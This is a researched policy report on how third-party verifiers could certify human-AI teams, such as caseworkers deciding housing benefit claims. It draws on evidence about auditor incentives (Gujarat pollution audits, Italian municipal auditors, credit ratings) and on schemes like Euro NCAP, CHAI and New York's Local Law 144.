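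The best evidence comes from real use, but Green would not allow real use until the evidence exists. A staged introduction could solve this. For a few months, the software could record recommendations that nobody sees while caseworkers decide claims as usual. The office would learn how accurate the software and the caseworkers each are alone. It could then show caseworkers the recommendations for a random selection of claims, with an expert checking those decisions before any refusal went out, and expand the software's use only if the results were good.

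A more serious objection is that catching errors isn't the only reason to have a person in charge. Claimants may want someone who can listen to them, or think that a machine should not refuse anyone a home. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may have to stay in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons even if this makes decisions less accurate. That is reasonable, but it needs a justification other than error prevention. If the office keeps caseworkers to protect claimants' dignity, it shouldn't tell the public that they prevent mistakes until it has checked that they do.

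A negative team gain also does not mean that the city should remove the caseworkers. With the team at 88.5% and the AI at 90%, the city could let the AI decide alone, but it could also give caseworkers only the kinds of claim on which they outperform the AI, allow them more time, or require a second opinion before they overturn a recommendation. Testing these alternatives would be more useful than issuing a certificate that records only the −1.5-point difference.

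### Field methods for verifiers

Controlled experiments can be too artificial, while a verifier may not get access to a real workplace. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, offers a compromise. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a plan to have large panels of people do realistic tasks remotely with commercial AI systems. Researchers would also run scripted chatbot sessions through the same scenarios, without people, to see what human use changes.

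For each session, FRAME would log whether the person used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also report where they became confused or gave up. The researchers would then sort the sessions into categories such as use, reliance and abandonment, have a language model do the same, and compare the results.

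The results would fall into six groups: how much people use the system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups of people, early signs of harm, value to the organisation and longer-term social effects. The second is closest to what the benefits office needs, because it includes rework, over-reliance and the mental effort of checking the AI's output. But FRAME has not settled the formulas for any of the six, and Schwartz and Waters describe a plan without reporting results.

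FRAME would recreate the workplace with invented cases and recruit suitable people, such as nurses or civil servants, instead of using an organisation's internal data. This would protect claimants' privacy, and a small office could use results that a larger sponsor had paid for. But a panel of civil servants at home will not have the office's managers, backlog or software settings. The panel could show that an assistant tends to cause over-reliance, which would help an office decide whether to buy it, but could not certify that the office's own staff avoid the problem. FRAME itself is meant to evaluate the AI system, not the people using it.

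Both researchers also helped write the network proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, and FRAME sells sponsored trials. They say that sponsors can pose questions and pay for studies, but university policy governs the methods and publication. A verifier who used FRAME's results should still check who sponsored the studies.

To recreate an office, someone has to find out what matters there. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes a companion method for gathering this information and putting it in a brief for evaluators. The paper applies the method only to a hypothetical public-sector case, and leaves open how it would work with real deadlines, staffing and budgets.

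NIST has piloted a programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It tests the model with fixed prompts, has people try to make the system break its rules (*red teaming*), and has people use it for ordinary purposes (field testing). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers asked the applications for information about television series without spoilers, meal plans that fitted dietary restrictions, or help arranging trips.

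The pilot shows why a model test can't replace a field test. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, one meal-planning application scored 6.30 with fixed prompts but 2.80 in field testing, while an application for discussing television scored 2.29 with fixed prompts and 4.29 in field testing. NIST (2025) presents these as example scores and warns against comparing the applications with each other. Still, for each application, the model test alone would have given a misleading picture of ordinary use, and no simple correction would have fixed both.

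Judging the conversations was hard too. Before calibration, annotators deciding whether an application had broken a rule answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgments (15%). Those rules were about television spoilers and recipes, and judging whether an application had broken a rule about benefits law could easily be harder. NIST was still working on how to account for such uncertainty in the final score.

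ARIA's field testers rated whether the information seemed accurate, whether they trusted the application and whether they would take the recommended trip. These ratings cover the testers' experience and intentions, but not whether they made a good decision. The testers also had no professional duty to overrule the AI. To assess a team in a benefits office, a verifier would also need the correct decision for each claim and a record of who was responsible for making it.

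NIST doesn't offer ARIA as a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST is still developing the approach, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning similar evaluations. A separate draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. A verifier could use either document to plan a test of the office, but someone would still have to set the pass mark.

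### What a certificate could cover now

A human-AI team's accuracy on a defined task can already be certified in some workplaces. Experts must be able to agree on the right answers, there must be enough cases, and the workplace must log the AI's recommendations and the final decisions. Reading scans and deciding routine benefit claims can meet these conditions. A certificate could then state, for instance, that between March and May an office's 40 caseworkers, using version 4.2 of the AI system, wrongly refused 1.5% to 2.9% of the claimants they rejected.

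A team's performance is harder to measure on open-ended work. When a caseworker and an AI write a letter together, there may be many good versions and no single right answer. A verifier could certify particular features, such as whether the letter gives the correct appeal deadline, but a certificate for its overall quality would depend heavily on who judged the letter.

Verifiers can test fairness only after someone has defined it. If 80% of claimants in one district qualify for housing benefit and 60% in another, an office that made no mistakes would refuse 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. The districts would have the same error rate but different refusal rates. A certificate that only called the office fair would not show which rate the verifier had checked.

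Error rates for small groups are also hard to compare. To tell a 3% rate of wrong refusals from a 6% rate, a verifier needs about 750 refusals from each group. If the office refuses 5,000 claims a year and a tenth of them are from recent movers, the verifier will have only 500 refusals to check for that group. It could make up part of the shortfall by checking more refusals from everyone else, or combine several offices' results, but for very small groups it will often have to report that it can't tell. Checking the software for bias wouldn't show whether the team wrongly refuses some groups more often, because caseworkers might correct the software's errors more often for some groups than for others.

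Loss of skill takes longer to detect than most certificates last. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

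*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports a similar problem among students. In this randomised experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but later scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The experiment tested how students learn a skill, not whether people keep one they already have, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their own estimates of team performance do not establish what happens to skills over time.

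Team gain can even rise because people are getting worse at the task. Suppose the team is right on 93% of claims, unaided caseworkers on 92% and the AI on 90%. The team gain is one point. If the caseworkers' unaided accuracy later falls to 88% while the team stays at 93%, the gain rises to three points, because the team is now compared with the AI's 90%. The office would look more successful even though it had become less able to cope with a software failure. To avoid being misled, it should measure unaided accuracy before introducing the assistant and every year afterwards. A certificate could report both figures, but it could not guarantee that the caseworkers would keep their skill.

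To assess accountability, a verifier could take 100 refusals at random and count how many name the person who decided, give a reason that matches the file and tell the claimant how to appeal. It could also ask whether the named caseworker had the time and authority to decide differently. But the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has described how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures, a position she calls a "moral crumple zone". An office could name someone on every refusal and still leave its caseworkers in that position. Legislators and courts should decide whether the caseworker, the manager or the developer answers for a wrong refusal, and a verifier should not present a certificate as settling that question.

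## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

A verifier can measure a benefits office's errors correctly and still report too few of them. Suppose the limit is again 3% wrong refusals, and the verifier finds 17 among 500, or 3.4%. If it excludes three of the 17 as debatable, the rate falls to 2.8% and the office passes. A verifier that the office chose and could replace next year has a reason to call those three cases debatable.

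Advocates of competition among verifiers expect them to stay honest for fear of losing their licences or reputations. Critics such as Weil expect companies to look for lenient verifiers, and verifiers to meet that demand.

Reputation does have some effect. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron, and *Reputation Effects in the Market of Certifiers* (Tóth, 2014) found that auditors with signs of lower quality lost business afterwards. But investors had just seen what a bad audit could cost them, and they could influence which auditors companies hired. People refused housing benefit have no such influence over which verifier an office hires.

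### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on this question took place in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how industrial plants got their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards like those in licensing laws: the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any who filed false reports, and no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit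 of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

For 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then *back-checked* a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

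The other 240 plants kept the usual arrangement. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked some of these too, without warning the auditors. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

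Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this to roughly 5%.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely for small excesses. Similarly, a benefits office with 4% wrong refusals might ignore an accurate report if the regulator pursued only offices with 20%.

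### Which part of the package worked?

Each plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much any one part contributed. But several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the whole improvement, and neither can auditors becoming more honest simply because they had more money.

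Weaker evidence supports two of the parts. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, though the researchers did not randomise this change. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the usual arrangement also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they expected more checks.

A simple calculation shows why the parts may need each other. Let *G* be the future profit a verifier protects by being lenient, *S* the money it saves by skipping work, *q* the chance that a re-check exposes it, and *L* what it then loses. Honest work pays if

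*q* × *L* > *G* + *S*

If *G* is $30,000, *S* is $20,000 and *q* is 20%, the penalty must exceed $250,000. If an outsider assigns the work regardless of past findings, *G* falls to about zero and any penalty above $100,000 is enough. But if nobody re-checks, *q* is zero, and even a randomly assigned verifier earns more by skipping the work. Paying the verifier more wouldn't help either, because it could skip the work and keep the extra money.

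Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might have weakened after two years, for instance if back-checkers had begun colluding with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in March 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. The audited company can therefore still pay, as long as it can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

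The Gujarat data also offer some support for reputation. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same researchers, compared 17 auditors whom plants had chosen themselves. Most reported too little pollution, but a few were accurate and still found clients. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than those at the 25th, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Their client plants also received 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. So a market can support some honest verifiers, but the plants that most need one can avoid them.

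### When Italian mayors lost their choice of auditor

Italy changed how auditors are assigned without adding back-checks or changing the rules on pay. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who review their municipalities' budgets. A 2011 law replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants, and each municipality switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

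Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards hardly any did. Municipalities' net surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly because they collected more property tax.

Vannutelli's case is closer to the benefits office than a textile plant is, because the audited body is a local government. It suggests that taking away the audited body's power to choose its auditor can help even when the rules on pay stay the same. But the reform also brought in new auditors and ended reappointments, and these auditors advise municipalities as well as check them. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports.

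According to Vannutelli's later summary, the effects were largest where mayors had probably had the most influence over auditors, but they also grew with the auditor's expertise. A lottery for the benefits office should therefore include only verifiers who know benefits law and can test caseworkers. The lottery would also need political protection. In December 2019, large Italian municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

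### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. The agencies had well-known names and government recognition, which are supposed to keep verifiers honest, but these didn't prevent the inflated ratings.

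Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial pressure contributed. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

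In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge banks upfront. This should make it harder for a bank to withhold a fee because it dislikes the rating, but the bank can still choose a different agency next time.

### The certifier of PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). PIP then made breast implants with an undeclared gel and hid this from the certifier.

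In 2021 a French appeal court upheld TÜV's liability. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP's purchases of authorised gel didn't match the number of implants it made, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports.

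TÜV Rheinland disagrees, saying in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its legal role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. German courts rejected claims against TÜV Rheinland in more than 240 decisions, according to the company's *PIP breast implants* (2023). In May 2023 France's highest court held that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports, but the court also overturned at least part of the appeal judgments and sent the case back to a court in Lyon.

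It is therefore hard to blame the payment rule alone. A certifier chosen by a regulator might have missed the gel too if it had checked only procedures and announced every visit. But the appeal court's point about purchases is useful for a benefits office, where a verifier could compare the number of refusal letters sent with the number of refusals logged. If the office had sent 5,000 letters but logged only 4,600 refusals, the verifier should look for the missing 400 before calculating an error rate.

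### Overseeing the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. The board decides who may audit public companies, reviews parts of their audits, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The act also restricts what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this.

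In the formula above, the PCAOB raises *q* and *L* but leaves most of *G* in place. Congress changed several rules for the whole market at once, so it is hard to tell how much the board itself has improved audits. Still, a state could copy this approach quickly, because it needs only a good inspectorate, not a central fund.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has more control over the outside experts, called "skilled persons", who review financial firms at the firms' expense. It sets the scope of each review and must approve any expert the firm chooses.

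The FCA ordered 31 such reviews in 2025/26 but appointed the expert itself in only five of them. Eleven expert firms did all the work. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each. Between April and June 2026 the FCA ordered eight more and appointed the expert in none of them, according to its *Skilled person reviews*.

So a regulator that can choose the reviewer may seldom do so. The FCA's approval and control of the scope should limit leniency, but we can't tell from the figures whether experts are more lenient when firms choose them. The average cost also shows how expensive a deep investigation can be when the company pays and the regulator sets the scope, though a review of 40 caseworkers should cost far less than one of a bank.

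### Four payment rules compared

Nobody has tested all four arrangements side by side, so the table is partly a matter of judgement.

| Rule | Leniency | Cost | Speed | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Highest risk, because a strict verifier may lose the client | Competition keeps prices low, perhaps too low for proper work | Fast, since it takes only a contract | Low for a private company, but a public office can pick a friendly examiner |
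| Regulator chooses, company pays | Lower risk, though the verifier may hope to sell the company other services | The company pays and can't shop around, but a tender can limit the price | Slower, unless the regulator keeps a list of approved verifiers | Ministers may lean on the regulator |
| Pooled fund assigns | Lower risk, especially with random assignment | Companies share the fees and the cost of administration | Slow to set up, but software could then assign verifiers immediately | Companies may lobby over fees and the fund's board |
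| Public budget pays | Low risk from the company, since it isn't a customer | Taxpayers pay | Depends on staff and the yearly budget | Highest, because politicians can cut the budget after an embarrassing report |

For a public benefits office, the first and last rules can look alike because taxpayers pay under both, but the verifier's incentives depend on who inside government controls the contract. If the head of the benefits office controls it, the verifier has much the same reason to be lenient as a plant's auditor in Gujarat. It would be better for an outside body, such as a state auditor, to control it.

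The most practical arrangement may be the one Gujarat adopted in 2015. The state auditor could draw a verifier at random from a qualified list, and the office would pay a fixed fee. This would remove most of the pressure on the verifier without a new national fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. A small office might still need a subsidy, and the fee would have to cover real testing. A single term of about three years, with no reappointment, would give the verifier time to learn the office's rules and records.

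### How to back-check the benefits office

Gujarat's back-checkers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. A human-AI team is harder to re-check because its members learn, get tired and react to being tested. If a second verifier gets a worse result, the first may have been lenient, or the team's performance may have dropped between the two tests.

The office's old files avoid much of this problem, since they don't change. Suppose the verifier rechecked 500 refusals and reported 12 as wrong, but hid another 18. A back-checker could take 100 of the 488 refusals that the verifier called correct and have two experts decide each one without seeing the verifier's opinion. If each expert spent 20 minutes per file, this would take about 67 hours in total. On average, the sample would contain between three and four of the hidden errors.

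But honest experts sometimes disagree. If they would overturn 2.5% of the verifier's "correct" findings, the back-checker should expect two or three disagreements with an honest verifier and about six with the lenient one. Flagging any verifier with six or more disagreements would catch the lenient one only a little more than half the time, and would wrongly flag an honest one about 4% of the time. Across five offices with the same pattern, the expected totals would be about 12 for an honest verifier and 30 for the lenient one. Flagging totals of 20 or more would then catch the lenient verifier about 98% of the time. The designation body should therefore judge a verifier on several offices together, much as Gujarat's accuracy pay averaged many readings.

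A back-checker can use old files to count how many refusals were wrong, but not to confirm what happened when the verifier planted bad recommendations in the caseworkers' queues. That requires a new test with the caseworkers, using different claims because they may remember the original ones. If the back-checker returns three months later, the backlog may also have grown.

Running both tests at once would be better. In the same month that the verifier plants its 200 bad recommendations, the back-checker could secretly plant 200 of its own, matched for difficulty. In an office that handles 1,000 claims a day, these 400 would add about 2% to the month's workload. If the verifier reported that caseworkers caught 60% of its planted errors and the back-checker found that they caught only 45% of its own, a busy month could not explain the difference. The verifier might have used easier claims than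 it said, warned the office or misreported the results.

Checking a random 20% of audits this way might be enough, as in Gujarat, provided that neither the verifier nor the office knows which ones. The back-checker should also have no business to win from either of them. Gujarat used colleges that never audited this class of plant, and a university or state audit office could do the same job here. Because the live test is noisier, any bonus or penalty should depend mainly on the file checks, and a large gap between the two live tests should lead to an investigation before anyone loses a licence.

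## What users, workers and regulators add: evidence from running schemes

A back-check can expose a verifier that under-reports the benefits office's wrong refusals, but it won't find a problem that nobody told either verifier to look for. Caseworkers may know that the assistant does worst on claims from recent movers. Claimants may care most about the rent they can't pay while they wait for an appeal. Supporters of giving these groups a role in verification hope to use such knowledge. Sceptics expect more meetings and a certificate that looks fairer than it is because claimants were consulted.

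Five schemes offer some evidence, though none began as an experiment on this question and only the Euro NCAP scheme scores a person and a machine together.

| Scheme | Who controls it | Role of users or workers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP's assisted-driving grades | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers | Consumer organisations are members and have held a board seat | How much a car helps, and how well it keeps the driver engaged |
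| Coalition for Health AI | A nonprofit that large hospitals and technology companies helped found | Patient advocates can join its working groups | AI models, and hospitals' procedures for using them |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | A government agency and its foundation | Deployers help design the tests, but the public has no formal role | AI applications |
| International Accord | Unions and clothing brands, with equal votes | Unions vote, and workers report hazards | Factory buildings and safety |
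| New York City's Local Law 144 | A city agency enforces it, and employers or vendors hire the auditors | Job applicants get a notice and can complain | Hiring tools |

### Euro NCAP's score for a car and its driver

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars in Europe, describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. Its members elect its president, and they have chosen the head of an international group of consumer-testing organisations (Euro NCAP, 2020). Carmakers can ask a laboratory to correct its test set-up, but they may not change anything themselves, and Euro NCAP's secretariat settles disagreements.

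Since 2018 Euro NCAP has graded systems that steer and control speed on main roads while the driver stays responsible. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out three scores, each out of 100. *Vehicle assistance* (*A*) covers how well the car steers, keeps its distance and follows speed limits. *Driver engagement* (*E*) covers how well it keeps the driver informed, attentive and able to intervene. *Safety backup* (*B*) covers what the car does if a sensor fails, the driver falls asleep or a crash is imminent. The total is

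score = min(*A*, *E*) + *B*

A car needs 160 points for Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry. The formula uses the lower of *A* and *E*, so a carmaker gets no credit for an assistance score above the car's driver engagement score.

Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) gave the car 96.1 for assistance but only 30.9 for engagement. Euro NCAP counted only the lower of these two scores and added 94.8 for backup, so the total was 125.7 and the grade was Moderate. Averaging assistance and engagement would have raised the total to 158.3, just short of Very Good.

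Tesla lost engagement points partly because the car had an internal camera but didn't use it to monitor the driver. It also scored only 1 out of 25 for driving collaboration. In this part of the 2026 protocol, the laboratory steers as if avoiding a pothole at 72 km/h and measures how hard the driver has to push against the system and whether the system keeps helping afterwards. A similar test in the benefits office would record how much time and paperwork it takes to overturn a recommendation.

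The other engagement points are easier to earn. Tesla got 10 of the 25 points for consumer information, and Euro NCAP objected to the name "Autopilot" and the advertising. The 2026 protocol gives 10 points for a name that includes a word like "assist" and 5 for accurate marketing. Adding those 15 points to the 2025 scores would bring the total to 140.7, enough for Good, without any change to how the car monitors its driver. Accurate names probably reduce over-reliance, but it seems generous to let a new name make that much difference.

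A good backup score can also make up for poor engagement, because the formula adds the two. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* lists the MG ZS as Moderate too, with 65% for the balance of assistance and engagement and 62% for backup. Its total is close to the Tesla's, but a buyer worried about over-reliance should prefer the MG.

The grade describes what the car does to keep drivers engaged, not how engaged ordinary drivers are. A car could give all the required warnings and still have drivers who ignore them. For driver monitoring, the carmaker submits a file with a predicted score, and the laboratory spot-checks it.

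Some drivers want the warnings gone. After Euro NCAP assessed the Deepal S07 in 2024, the carmaker let drivers switch off its distraction alerts permanently. Euro NCAP said the carmaker should have responded to users' complaints by making the system more reliable. Users were right that the system had a fault, but letting them switch off the alerts made the car less safe. Euro NCAP announced that its 2026 protocols place more emphasis on driver monitoring, including its reliability and whether users accept it.

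The assisted-driving grade remains separate from the better-known star rating, but the two have been linked since 2026. A car with assisted driving gets no driver-monitoring points towards its stars unless it earns at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for driving collaboration.

### Large hospitals and the Coalition for Health AI

The founders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit, include Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft. Several of its leaders and two federal health officials proposed a national network of *assurance laboratories*, which would test AI models on patient data. A small clinic could then use a laboratory's results instead of running a study it couldn't afford. CHAI later drafted requirements for certifying the laboratories and a standard label that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits.

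Large hospitals are well suited to host these laboratories because they have the patient records and the statisticians. But some of them also develop AI, so a start-up's competitor could end up testing its product. In 2024 Republican members of Congress complained about this conflict of interest, and in 2025 Trump administration officials accused CHAI of serving large incumbents.

A hospital that tests products competing with its own has a clear incentive to treat them unfairly, although the complaint doesn't prove that any laboratory has done so. CHAI could reduce this conflict of interest by barring hospitals from such testing. CHAI also has thousands of member organisations, which helps only if the smaller ones can influence its decisions. A rural clinic may struggle to release a nurse for an afternoon, while a large company can pay someone to attend every working group.

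In 2025 CHAI began working with the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 20,000 US healthcare organisations. In guidance published that September, they asked hospitals to monitor AI tools locally, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. They planned to follow this with a voluntary certification. The partnership could reach far more hospitals than the laboratories could, and confidential reporting lets doctors and nurses describe failures that a model test would miss.

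CHAI's laboratories would test models, and its guidance concerns a hospital's procedures, so neither certifies a human-AI team. Neither requires anyone to measure how well doctors read scans with the software, although some US medical device rules do.

### Singapore's pairs of deployers and testers

Singapore gave deployers a practical role in testing. In February 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which the authority set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Google, IBM and Microsoft are among the leading members that help set the foundation's direction, but patients and bank customers have no equivalent role.

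In the pilot, general benchmarks gave testers little information about the risks of a particular application, so they had to work out with each deployer what could go wrong. Deployers seldom had suitable test data ready. Testers often needed to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. When they used a language model to grade answers, they had to check its grades against human judgement.

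For the benefits office, the need to choose the risks together is the most useful of these. A testing firm might spend its budget on checking whether the assistant can be tricked into using offensive language, while the office's managers know that the office's register data are often a month out of date. But managers may not mention every weakness, particularly one that makes them look bad, and caseworkers and claimants would have less reason to leave it out.

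Taking part was voluntary, so the deployers were probably more willing than most to let outsiders examine their applications. The pilot tested the applications but didn't measure how often their users caught mistakes. In July 2025 Singapore followed it with an ongoing Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents.

### Unions with a vote on factory safety

The International Accord gives workers' representatives more power than any of the AI schemes. It grew out of the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in April 2013, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands had been paying for supplier audits for years. Within weeks of the collapse, unions and brands signed a legally binding agreement on fire and building safety.

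Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Engineers under an independent chief inspector, not the committee, decided whether a particular building was safe, and their findings were published. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and had to stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. Workers could report hazards and refuse work they reasonably believed to be unsafe.

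The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million. A union representative who thought a brand was neglecting repairs at its suppliers therefore had a remedy other than resigning from the committee in protest.

Inspectors covered more than 1,600 factories, and by the end of the decade the scheme reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel scheme that North American brands ran without union control, reported a similar figure. This makes it hard to show how much the unions' votes added, but it doesn't show that they were useless, because many factories belonged to both schemes and the Alliance may have felt pressure to match its rival.

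Better evidence supports a more modest role, in which workers take part in checks at their own factory and an outside body makes sure that managers let them. The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised experiment with the Alliance in 84 Bangladeshi factories, some of which were pressed to obey a law requiring joint worker-manager safety committees. Enforcing the law improved compliance and had small positive effects on safety.

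In 2020 a new council took over the work in Bangladesh. Factory owners hold a third of its seats, alongside brands and unions. The broader agreement became the International Accord in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan. Giving owners seats may help with cooperation, but it also gives them a say in how their own factories are inspected. A council for benefits offices would likewise have to decide whether to give seats to the offices' managers.

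### New York's hiring law and the human exemption

New York City's Local Law 144 gives users much less power. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, applicants can complain to the department if an employer doesn't comply. But they don't help choose the auditor or design the audit.

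The audit centres on an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, but the city's law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 can stay in use once the employer has published the figure.

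The ratio also covers only the tool's selections, so it doesn't include any disparity that recruiters add afterwards. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and recruiters then interview 40 of those men and 24 of those women. The published audit shows a ratio of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6.

Many human-AI teams fall outside the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city's rules limit this to three situations: the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, it is the most important factor, or the employer uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement. An employer can say that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters consider the score along with everything else and make the final decision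 themselves, and no one has to approve that conclusion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them.

A recruiter can have the formal power to decide and still rely heavily on the tool. The city could measure the tool's influence by having an employer hide its recommendation on a random tenth of applications. If recruiters rejected 95% of the applicants the tool recommended rejecting when they saw its recommendation, but only 60% when it was hidden, the tool would be causing many of the rejections, whatever the employer's policy said. Under this test, the law would cover an employer whose recruiters relied too heavily on the tool, whereas at present involving a recruiter can exempt the employer.

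Groves and colleagues, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools covered. Civil society groups and auditors also commented on the draft rules, but the open consultation didn't give everyone equal influence.

### What the New York audits produced

Nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116, in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report said that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has broken the law or decided that it doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues, whose earlier search found 13 different reports, called this "null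 compliance".

Many of the published audits also lack demographic data for some applicants. In the example above, suppose 25 more people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced five of them. If all 25 were women, the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that allowing for such missing data could often bring a tool's ratio below the 0.8 threshold. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

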